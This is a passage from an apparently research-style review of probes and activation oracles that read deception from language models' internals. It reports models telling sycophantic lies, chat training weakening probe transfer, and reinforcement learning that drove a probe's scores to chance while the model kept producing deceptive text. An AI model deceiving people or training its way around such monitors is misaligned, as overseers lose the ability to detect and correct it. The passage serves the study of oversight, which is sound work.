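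The variable was also easy to detect. A classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.99, so the probe may have detected little more than mathematical vocabulary. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a truth direction would move or to what would happen in a larger model.

Ying and colleagues tested truth probes on two Llama models before and after the training that turns a base model into a chat model. They fitted new probes to each version, using ordinary true and false statements. These probes detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions, but 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Chat training had apparently made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other lies. Because each version already had its own probes, refitting on the same kinds of statement would not have restored the lost transfer.

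The activation oracles are the clearest case here of a readout that kept working after the model changed. They were trained on the original model and also worked on versions fine-tuned to have a secret or a new tendency, but that fine-tuning was not designed to disrupt the readout. Training that penalises a probe's output poses a greater risk to a readout. Kumar cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which reinforcement learning reduced a probe's scores to chance while the model went on producing deceptive text. Kumar adds that Gupta and Jenner tested only the penalised probe, so a new probe might still have found the deception.
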